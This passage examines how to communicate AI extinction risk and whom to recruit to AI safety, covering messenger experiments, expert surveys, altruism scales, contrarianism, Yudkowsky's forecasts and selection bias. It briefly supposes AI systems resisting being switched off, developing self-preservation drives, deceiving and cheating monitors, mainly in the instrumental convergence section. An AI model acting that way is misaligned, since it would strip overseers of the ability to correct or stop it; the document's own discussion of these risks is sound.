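A proper test would show five groups of people the same sentence about extinction, attributed to nobody, AI scientists, the heads of AI companies, retired generals or religious leaders. Detecting an effect size of 0.1 between any two versions would take about 1,570 people per group, or about 7,850 in total. At the rate Elsey and Moss paid, roughly 76 cents for a four-minute survey, participant payments would come to about $6,000. The results could help a campaign decide whether to spend a year seeking support from religious leaders or from computer scientists.

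### Messengers on other questions about AI

Experiments on less frightening claims about AI offer some guidance. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (*Science Communication*, February 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about scientific consensus raised people's estimates of how far scientists agreed. The higher estimates made people more hopeful and more favourable towards AI, and so more willing to support AI research and tell others about it.

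The experiments suggest that the gateway model can work for AI as well as for climate change. But they tested support for beneficial AI, not belief in a danger. A warning has to work through fear or worry, and people may resist frightening news in a way they don't resist good news. Companies can also use consensus messages, so a person might read both that scientists agree AI will help cure diseases and that scientists fear it will kill everyone.

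Another experiment compared scientists with journalists as messengers. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either no message or a short text from one of the two, favourable or unfavourable, about AI's effects on the environment. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100. The unfavourable text lowered the average rating by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. The favourable text raised it by 20 points from the scientist and 21 from the journalist.

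The messenger made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes, how much people wanted a refrigerator with AI in it. With so many outcomes, one such result could easily be chance. What the text claimed mattered far more than whether the scientist or the journalist delivered it. However, the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both groups may have been trusting scientists. A fairer test of expert authority would compare the scientist with somebody who had no scientific backing.

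These results also show that a text can change opinions much more than it changes support for policy. The unfavourable text lowered opinions of AI's environmental impact by about 29 points overall but raised support for regulating AI companies by only 5 points, on a scale of the same length.

### How people see AI scientists

A warning from AI scientists may work differently from one by climate scientists because people think less well of AI scientists. In *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists*, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a panel of American adults interviewed between 2023 and 2025 rated scientists on credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and the benefits of their work. They rated AI scientists lower overall than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences.

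It is unclear whether distrust of AI scientists would weaken their warnings about extinction. Someone who thinks they are careless may ignore their advice about everything, including danger, or may readily believe them when they admit that their work is dangerous, because the admission goes against their own interests. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024) proposes that a consensus message teaches people about scientists as well as about the climate. Similarly, a reader who learns that the people building AI think it could kill everyone may conclude that AI is dangerous, that its builders are reckless, or both. Either conclusion might lead the reader to support regulation, but someone who considers the builders reckless may not want their advice on how to write it.

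People's political views predicted their opinions of climate science much better than their opinions of AI. The lead author, Dror Walter, said that AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet", according to *AI perceived more negatively than climate science or science in general* (2025). While that lasts, AI scientists have one advantage over climate scientists: their warnings have a better chance of reaching people in both parties.

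### What to report when experts disagree

The larger difficulty is that some risks have no expert consensus to report. Climate campaigners can cite the finding that 97% of climate scientists agree humans are causing global warming, but no comparable share of AI researchers has endorsed any clear statement about extinction.

Even agreement among a large majority of experts may not make a risk more credible. Većkalov and colleagues also tested a longer message, which added that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis. It was no better than the 97% message alone at making people believe in a crisis, worry or support public action. People may have already known roughly how many experts thought this, since their average estimate was only 4 points too low. Or 88% may not be high enough, because even a little disagreement among scientists can make a consensus message less convincing.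 If the second explanation is right, citing expert support for a statement that a quarter of AI experts disagree with probably won't persuade people much.

Surveys of AI experts give very different impressions depending on the question. Ananya Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam read and sorted 3,718 answers. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse with 10% and misinformation with 9%. About 3% named existential risk, and another 4% mentioned aligning or controlling AI. Together with all the answers about advanced AI, unspecified dangers and human disempowerment, these make up at most 12% of the total, since some answers fell under several headings.

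Karanam calls this a "clear corrective" to media hype about existential risk. It shows that extinction isn't what most researchers think of first. But the researchers weren't asked how likely extinction was, and one who put the chance at 5% might still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did ask about probability in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, and their results sound much more alarming. In late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk from AI over three rounds of the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no further precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous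 capabilities such as deception and weapons design.

A campaigner could quote these figures accurately and still mislead people. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. A run of expensive cyberattacks could meet the definition without killing anyone, and a disaster that killed a million people would leave more than 99.9% of humanity alive. The figures are also averages, so 10% may combine answers of 1% from some experts and 40% from others.

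Field's survey shows how much the same experts' answers can depend on wording. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. They may have thought the danger was real but exaggerated by others. An advocate could accurately quote the 77%, and an opponent the 43%.

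Field found that experts tended to see AI either as a tool that people could control and switch off, or as something more like an agent with drives of its own. Those who knew less about the theory of AI safety were more likely to see it as a tool. Among the experts surveyed, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain more of the scepticism than disagreement does, in which case teaching the theory could produce consensus. But people who are already worried also have more reason to learn the theory, so the worry may come first. The link between knowledge and opinion was also fairly weak, and only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied.

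Researchers have even argued about whether to survey experts on catastrophic AI risk. AI Impacts has surveyed thousands of AI researchers, and according to Field about 40% of them gave more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how extinction would happen. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern. Anyone who bases a consensus message on that survey can expect critics to cite van Erven's objection.

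According to *The gateway (mis)belief model*, misinformation can lower people's estimates of scientific agreement about the climate, which in turn lowers their support for action. Opponents of AI regulation can lower estimates of expert agreement about AI risk without misinformation, by quoting Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and has put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%.

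Advocates can deal with this problem honestly in two ways. They can report agreement on a weaker claim, as in the 2023 statement, which addressed the risk's priority but not its probability. Readers may then assume that the signatories agree on more. Or advocates can present the disagreement itself as the reason for caution, as the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement did when it called for a ban on superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be built safely. Similarly, a parent who hears that one paediatrician in three considers a toy dangerous will probably take it away without waiting for the others to agree. But the child can do without the toy, whereas people who expect AI to cure diseases may want stronger evidence before giving it up. These expert surveys all predate the incidents of summer 2026, so experts may now agree more.

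### What people think everyone else thinks

A campaign that can't report agreement among experts may still be able to report agreement among the public. This could help if there is pluralistic ignorance, meaning that many people are privately worried but each thinks few others are.

People misjudge one another's views on climate change. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, cite a survey of 125 countries in which 69% of people were willing to give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but respondents thought only 43% of others were. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, which compared 11 countries, also found that people underestimated how many others shared their views. Such mistakes can persist because people are more willing to contribute to a common effort when they think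 others will. Those who feel alone neither act nor speak up, and others take their silence for indifference.

Powdthavee and Geiger describe the evidence on telling people the real figure as mixed. Such corrections can encourage people to discuss climate change and act on it, but they tend to work best where the misunderstanding is large. A campaigner therefore needs to know how wrong people are before deciding whether a correction is worth the effort.

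Quinnipiac's poll found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI's possible threat to human survival, but nobody seems to have asked Americans what they think that figure is. Telling them might surprise them if they would guess 30%, but it would waste money if they would guess 70%. Apparently, no published experiment has tested whether telling people how many others worry about extinction from AI makes them take the risk more seriously or talk about it more.

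A correction could also discourage people. A researcher who has read a year of headlines about frightened scientists may overestimate how many colleagues share the fear. Learning about the 3% in the UCL survey could make them feel lonelier, much as the experts' 5% may have lowered the public's estimates of the risk. Field's 77% would probably have the opposite effect, so an organiser would need to ask the department a precise question and report the answer whatever it was.

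Such a test would be most useful if it measured whether people spoke about the risk, because a researcher who is already worried about AI only needs persuading that mentioning it at lunch won't be embarrassing.

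## Whether receptive people can be identified and judge well

Looking for receptive people is worthwhile only if a recruiter can recognise them before they have accepted the argument. How well they reason also matters, because a field full of people who believe in AI risk for bad reasons would do bad research and deserve much of the dismissal it met. The most relevant evidence comes from studies of effective altruists, whose movement has long recruited people to work on existential risk.

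### Scales for finding sympathisers

A team of psychologists ran ten studies to find out why some people like effective altruism as soon as they hear about it. They wrote a long list of moral statements, asked people to rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7, and dropped the statements that didn't predict interest in the movement. This left two scales of six statements each.

*Expansive altruism* is willingness to give up time or money for others, including people far away. High scorers say they would make significant sacrifices for strangers they will never meet, people in rich countries should donate a substantial part of their income, and suffering matters about equally regardless of species. *Effectiveness-focus* is willingness to choose what does the most good, even when that is uncomfortable. High scorers say people should usually help a larger group rather than a smaller one, even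 if that seems unfair, and that it is wrong to do some good when an alternative would do much more.

Among Americans who took the surveys online, the correlation between the two scales was only 0.23. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and this one means that about 5% (0.23 squared) of the variation in one scale goes along with the other. Many people are willing to sacrifice a lot for strangers or to rank good causes, but not both.

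The team then gave 259 Americans a short summary of effective altruism and asked what they thought of it.

| Response to the summary | Correlation with expansive altruism | Correlation with effectiveness-focus | Variation the two explain together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the ideas | 0.32 | 0.49 | about 29% |
| Interest in learning more | 0.47 | 0.21 | about 23% |
| Openness to changing career | 0.49 | 0.19 | about 25% |
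| Interest in signing up for a newsletter | 0.30 | 0.11 | about 9% |
| Interest in reading a book | 0.17 | 0.11 | about 3% |

The last column follows from the other two and from the overlap between the scales. The scales predict people's opinion of the movement fairly well, but are much worse at predicting whether they want to read a book about it. Part of the drop occurs because a yes-or-no answer carries less information than a rating. The 25% for changing career is suspect because one of the altruism statements is about changing career to help people in need. A reader who reanalysed the data argued that choosing statements because they predict interest makes the scales seem to predict better than they do.

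Few people score high on both scales. Of 534 Americans, 14% averaged at least 5 on each scale and 3% averaged at least 6. Among 226 effective altruists recruited through social media, the figures were 81% and 33%.

Suppose one American in 1,000 would become seriously involved after a good introduction, and 81% of these people would average at least 5 on both scales, compared with 14% of everyone else. About one in 170 of those who scored that high would then become involved. That is nearly six times the original rate, which would help a recruiter a good deal, but almost everyone who scored that high would still not become involved. The 81% is probably too high, because the effective altruists had already spent time in the movement. One reader agreed with most of the statements but doubted they would have before joining.

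The test is also easy to cheat on, because anyone applying for a scholarship can guess which answers the recruiter wants. The psychologists advised against using the scales for competitive selection.

### From a movement to a risk

Liking effective altruism is only a proxy for being open to an argument about a catastrophic risk. None of the twelve statements mentions a danger, an unpopular belief or a disagreement with experts. Effective altruists also work on poverty and animal welfare, so a person could score 7 on every statement and still dismiss extinction from AI as science fiction. A person with low scores could also be receptive to Zabel's suggested message, that a reckless few might get you and your family killed, because it doesn't depend on concern for distant strangers.

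The data are mixed. Effective altruists who considered existential risk the most important cause scored somewhat higher on both scales than those who chose global poverty. But when a teaching assistant gave the scales to 27 first-year students in a Stanford course called "Preventing Human Extinction", their average scores were no higher than the American public's, and only one student scored above 5 on both. The class was very small, but the students had presumably chosen it because the subject interested them, and selecting people by these scales would have excluded nearly all of them.

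Yudkowsky's account of lonely dissent suggests looking for people who care little about authority, and effective altruists seem to care about it less than most people do. In *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) compared 119 effective altruists with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 members of the general population. The effective altruists gave less moral weight than the general population to reciprocity, purity, heroism, property rights and deference to authority. Of these values, the organ donors gave less weight than the general population only to purity, so unusually generous people don't necessarily care less about authority.

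Law and colleagues hadn't predicted the result about authority and treated that comparison as exploratory. They also studied people already in the movement, who may have come to care less about authority after joining. And the questionnaire measures, in effect, whether people think they ought to obey those in charge, so someone could score low on it and still believe what physicists say about physics.

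A survey of ordinary people's worries offers recruiters less guidance. Travis M. reports in *Study Report* that the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans in October 2025 how concerned they were about 16 possible problems with AI. People who worried about one problem tended to worry about the others, so the researchers averaged each person's answers into a single score. They tried to predict that score from twelve facts about the person, including age, gender, education, income, politics, religiosity and self-rated knowledge of AI.

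Together the twelve facts explained 8% of the variation in concern. Twelve irrelevant facts would explain about 3% by chance in a sample of this size, so the true figure is probably nearer 5%. Women and more spiritual people were slightly more concerned, and none of the other facts made a noticeable difference.

A recruiter therefore can't find worried people by looking up their age, income or voting record. But the researchers didn't measure personality, moral attitudes or how readily people disagree with those around them, so receptiveness could still depend on traits like these. The score is also a poor measure of concern about extinction, because it gives cheating on school assignments and low-quality content as much weight as superintelligence. Someone could be very worried about scams and job losses while dismissing the idea that AI might kill everyone.

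Recruiters may not need a test, because people who finish a very long book about rationality, or who attend a lecture on extinction as Soares's Harvard audience did, have already identified themselves. The scales would be more useful for people who haven't come across the subject, such as new students choosing among university societies, but nobody has shown that the scales predict who will take a catastrophic risk seriously.

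### Unreceptive or just unfamiliar

Some people who seem unreceptive may never have come across the argument. Field's survey of AI experts gives this some support. The experts tended to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an agent with its own drives.

The view of AI as an agent draws on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with different goals would have reason to take some of the same steps. For example, a system that fetches coffee and one that proves theorems would each have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it couldn't finish its task once it was off. Field says in his abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of this idea, but in his detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, and about another 16% knew a little about it.

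Of the experts who knew the idea, 29% believed that future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of those who didn't know it. The gap was wider for *scalable oversight*, the study of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Of the experts who knew that subject, 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

However, unfamiliarity can't explain most of the disagreement. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity is associated with only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Some experts must also have met the idea under another name or worked it out for themselves, because 51% expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, but only 37% knew even a little about the term "instrumental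 convergence".

Some sceptics had also come across an argument and found it weak. One expert complained that the passage they had read naively extended a trend, and that the same reasoning would eventually imply impossibly small transistors. A better argument might change that person's mind, but a glossary wouldn't. A recruiter who dismisses every sceptic as a conformist would miss people like this expert, as well as those who have never heard an argument at all. In Field's survey, a third of the experts had at most heard of the most basic idea in the subject, the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue human values reliably.

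### Open to true claims and false ones

Even if a recruiter finds people who will listen to a strange claim, those people may also believe false claims, such as homeopathy. Yudkowsky acknowledged this worry in *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Three people hear the same 1,000 strange claims, 20 of which are true.

| Person | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are true |
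|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (accepts 10% of true claims and 1% of false ones) | 2 | about 10 | 17% |
| Open (accepts 80% and 20%) | 16 | 196 | 8% |
| Discerning (accepts 80% and 5%) | 16 | 49 | 25% |

The open person recognises eight times as many true claims as the cautious one, but is wrong about more than nine in ten of the strange things they believe. A recruiter would much rather have the discerning person, but can't tell the two apart by asking only about AI, because the open and the discerning person are equally likely to accept a sound warning about it.

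Tests of reasoning are somewhat reassuring about effective altruists. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, report further results from the same 360 people. Effective altruists enjoyed hard thinking more than the general population and did better on puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

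The effective altruists did not score higher on *actively open-minded thinking*, a measure of how strongly people believe in changing their minds when the evidence changes. But a study described by Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *People who pledge 10% of their income to charity*, found that people who had pledged at least that much, another group close to the movement, were more open-minded. So effective altruists are probably better than most people at avoiding simple mistakes, but the evidence that they are more willing to abandon a belief is mixed. That willingness is at least as important as skill at puzzles when a cause may turn out to be wrong.

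One blogger came to distrust contrarians after taking many of them seriously. In *Losing Faith In Contrarianism*, the blogger recalls being ready to bet at 2 to 1 that COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory, and giving real credence to Hanson's doubts about whether medicine improves health. After looking into each case, the blogger found the arguments unconvincing. The blogger thought such views spread because people enjoy attacking things that others value. Someone who thinks education is worthless may write a popular book about it, while academics who think it useful write literature reviews that hardly anyone reads.

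The blogger relied on a few cases, and readers disputed several of them. One reader pointed out that when a contrarian is right and argues well, other people adopt the view and it stops being contrarian, as happened with doubts about small studies in psychology. Anyone who judges contrarians by the views that are still unpopular will therefore underestimate them. Another reader thought contrarians had been right about AI, cryptocurrency and COVID-19, and that a few large successes could outweigh many failures. Somebody else replied that people had been right about those subjects for reasons other than contrarianism.

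That reply seems correct to me but incomplete, because readiness to dissent may let people act on good reasoning but doesn't make them reason well.

### Looking for people who are usually right

In a 2015 post on Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander considered how to find discerning people. He asked whether there is a *general factor of correctness*, so that people who are right about one disputed question tend to be right about unrelated ones, just as people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others. If so, an investor who knew no economics could look for economists who had believed early on, when it was unpopular, that people reached the Americas before the Clovis culture, and take their advice about shares.

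He was only half joking, but he saw four difficulties:

- People who always agree with the experts will score well without showing any special judgement, so the test should count only disagreements with experts.
- The factor might turn out to be intelligence or education under another name.
- People who believe in Bigfoot, telepathy and astrology may be wrong about most things. Their answers would create a correlation even if nobody was unusually good at being right.
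- High scorers might only be well *calibrated*, meaning that the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time.

The Bigfoot problem is the most serious one for a recruiter. Screening out people who believe everything is easy and would improve a group's average judgement, but it wouldn't show which of the remaining people were likely to be right about AI.

Alexander tried an improvised measure of calibration on a LessWrong survey. Better-calibrated respondents were slightly more likely to expect a global catastrophe fairly soon, but the correlation was about 0.08, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Many of those who expected a catastrophe may also have picked up the idea from LessWrong.

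He found more encouraging evidence in the Good Judgment Project, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others asked a few thousand people to forecast world events. A small group kept beating everyone else, and reportedly did up to 30% better than CIA analysts who had classified information. One was a pharmacist who said she didn't know much about international affairs. Good judgement of this kind evidently exists, and a recruiter could test for it. But the forecasts were all about international affairs, and events soon showed whether they were right. Nobody knows whether the same people would be good at estimating the chance of something that has never happened.

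Luck can also make a poor reasoner look prescient. One of Alexander's readers described a swindler who tells half of 1,000 people that a share price will rise and the other half that it will fall, then repeats this with whichever half heard the correct prediction. After eight rounds, about four people think the swindler is infallible. Similarly, if enough people each warn of a different disaster, someone will have predicted whichever one happens.

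Another reader contrasted Aristotle with the explorer Matthew Flinders. Aristotle proposed, for poor reasons, that there might be a continent around the South Pole. Flinders dismissed the idea in 1814, after many voyages into southern waters had failed to find one. Flinders had better reasons but was wrong, so a test that rewarded true beliefs would have chosen Aristotle.

Hanson recommends examining the reasons for a view. Since the consensus in a field is usually right, he looks for a contradiction between two fields' accepted results that experts in both have missed. He then judges which field is more likely to be right on that point and adopts its view, which makes him a contrarian in the other. He thinks this has helped him to be often contrarian yet usually right, and that it contributed to his work on prediction markets. But he doesn't say how often the method has failed, and his view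 of medicine was one of those that put the blogger off contrarians.

Finding a contradiction also doesn't settle which belief to give up. One reader defended veganism by arguing that people who condemn eating dogs have no good reason to eat pigs. Someone else could agree that this is inconsistent and conclude that eating dogs is fine.

The method gives no clear answer about AI, because no field has established that AI will cause extinction. Recruiters could still use it by asking candidates which accepted results their worry depends on and what would have to be false for them to stop worrying. Someone who likes the idea mainly because other people reject it will probably struggle to answer.

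### Yudkowsky's forecasts

Past forecasts are the most direct evidence of a dissenter's judgement. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, examined Yudkowsky's in 2022, after Yudkowsky had begun saying publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel argued that people should give this estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on the subject. He gave six examples:

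- In an essay last updated in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. He thought it would probably end in human extinction unless superintelligence came first.
- In 2001 he apparently expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed humans by 2020, and probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he imagined a few programmers building an AI in a basement that would rapidly improve itself. He thought it at least plausible that economic output could then multiply by 10²⁰ in little more than a week.
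- By the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, on the strength of arguments that Garfinkel thought had important gaps.
- In 2016 he gave a prominent place to *coherence arguments*, which start from a theorem about rational choice and draw conclusions about how advanced AI would behave. Garfinkel believed that later critics had shown that they imply little or nothing about this.
- He had never, as far as Garfinkel knew, publicly taken this mixed record into account.

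The forecasts from 1999 and 2001 failed. The basement scenario now looks wrong too, since AI has advanced through huge amounts of computing power and data, which Hanson had emphasised more than Yudkowsky had. The examples about doom and coherence are weaker, because they count as mistakes only if Garfinkel's criticisms of the arguments are right. Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a full review would surely give a better impression. He later conceded that he hadn't done enough to support his conclusion about how far to defer to Yudkowsky.

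Some readers thought it unfair to use such old material. Yudkowsky tells visitors to his website to regard anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person, and one reader compared quoting this material to digging up a high-school essay. Garfinkel answered that few people that young decide a technology is about to kill everyone and then help found an organisation to deal with it. He also thought the old belief was strikingly similar to the new one.

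An AI safety researcher made a more basic objection, that people who break new ground should be expected to have mixed track records, since only those who make bold claims can make spectacular mistakes. The researcher agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but thought pioneers were mainly useful for showing other people which arguments to take seriously.

A colleague replied that the probabilities matter to anyone dividing money between causes. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic can save humanity in only one case in 10,000, compared with one in two if the chance is 50%. For its effect on human survival, a grantmaker who believed the higher figure would therefore value work on pandemics 5,000 times less than one who believed the lower.

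Both researchers have a point. Yudkowsky's record is good evidence that he notices dangers early but poor evidence that he estimates their probability well, which is a different skill. Recruiting people for their readiness to dissent will tend to find people who notice dangers early. Garfinkel has since pointed out that someone who starts as a sceptic and is later persuaded gives better evidence of open-mindedness than a pioneer does. His example was Karnofsky, who was fairly dismissive of AI risk, later changed his mind, and wrote about what he had learned from the mistake. A recruiter looking only for people who agreed at once would have missed him.

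### What selection costs a field

Even excellent reasoners can go wrong together if they resemble one another too closely. Suppose that *n* people estimate a quantity, that their errors are equally large on average, and that any two people's errors have a correlation of *ρ*. The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average from this number of independent people:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

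If 100 people's errors have a correlation of 0.25 with each other, their combined judgment is about as reliable as that of four people whose errors are unrelated. Recruiting another 900 like them would still leave the group equivalent to about four.

Nobody has measured this correlation among people who work on AI risk, but selection does make a group's members more alike. Women made up 46% of the Americans who took the altruism scales, but only 27% of those who averaged at least 5 on both. Law and colleagues found that effective altruists were much more willing than the general population to accept harm to a few people for the benefit of many. In a later paper, they found that effective altruists were also worse at recognising emotions in written statements. A group like that might easily misjudge how a proposal would sound to everyone else without any of its members noticing.

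The 2008 debate may be an example of a shared blind spot. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and data because his picture of AI reflected the methods of the time, when people expected to write intelligence as code. Hanson, an economist, came closer to what happened. He was hardly an outsider, since he and Yudkowsky had been writing for the same blog, but he approached the subject differently.

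Outsiders seldom provide useful criticism. People who think a field's central claim is silly have little reason to study it closely enough to find its mistakes. Few opponents of fringe economics, for example, write blogs refuting it. Members of the field therefore hear mostly weak objections and may conclude that there are no strong ones.

Criticism from inside the movement may also be weak. Garfinkel worried about *deference cascades*, in which newcomers adopt a famous person's estimate and others then copy the newcomers, until one person's opinion looks like the opinion of many. People who care little about authority in general can apparently still defer to someone they admire. Law and colleagues also found that the effective altruists who most valued loyalty to their group tended to score higher on expansive altruism and effectiveness-focus. Some of the people most committed to the movement's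 ideas may therefore be reluctant to criticise it.

Selection also makes a field's agreement less persuasive to outsiders. A survey of homeopaths would find that nearly all think homeopathy works, but people who doubt it rarely become homeopaths. The same concern applies to Field's survey, which asked experts to rate the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. At most about ten safety researchers answered, and most had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship, so a sceptic could reasonably suspect that they were worried about these risks before they applied to it.

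One defence of Yudkowsky's record has the same weakness. The researcher who objected to Garfinkel's post thought that the effective altruism movement's shift towards many of Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade was compelling evidence in his favour. The shift is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because the movement had been giving his books to promising recruits.

People who work on AI risk can reply that every speciality attracts people who are interested in its subject. People who find volcanoes dull don't become volcanologists, but nobody ignores a volcanologist's warning for that reason. It would also be absurd to ask a field to recruit people who have no interest in what it studies.

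The reply works against anyone who dismisses the whole field on these grounds. But a student can become a volcanologist without believing that any particular volcano is about to erupt, and people soon learn whether a warning of an eruption was right. People often join AI safety because they already think a disaster is likely, and they can't check their estimates of extinction risk against a record. Outsiders therefore have more reason to discount those estimates than to discount the field's technical results, which a sceptic can check, for example by testing whether a monitoring method catches AI systems that cheat.

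This objection also doesn't apply to some of the people who warn about AI. Hinton and Bengio became famous for building AI long before they were known for warning about it, so a preference for worried recruits can't explain their worry. The field could get more evidence of this kind by choosing sceptical AI researchers at random and paying them to spend a week discussing the arguments with someone who can answer their objections. If many changed their minds, outsiders couldn't attribute that to recruitment, and if hardly any did, people worried about AI could no longer blame scepticism on unfamiliarity with the arguments.
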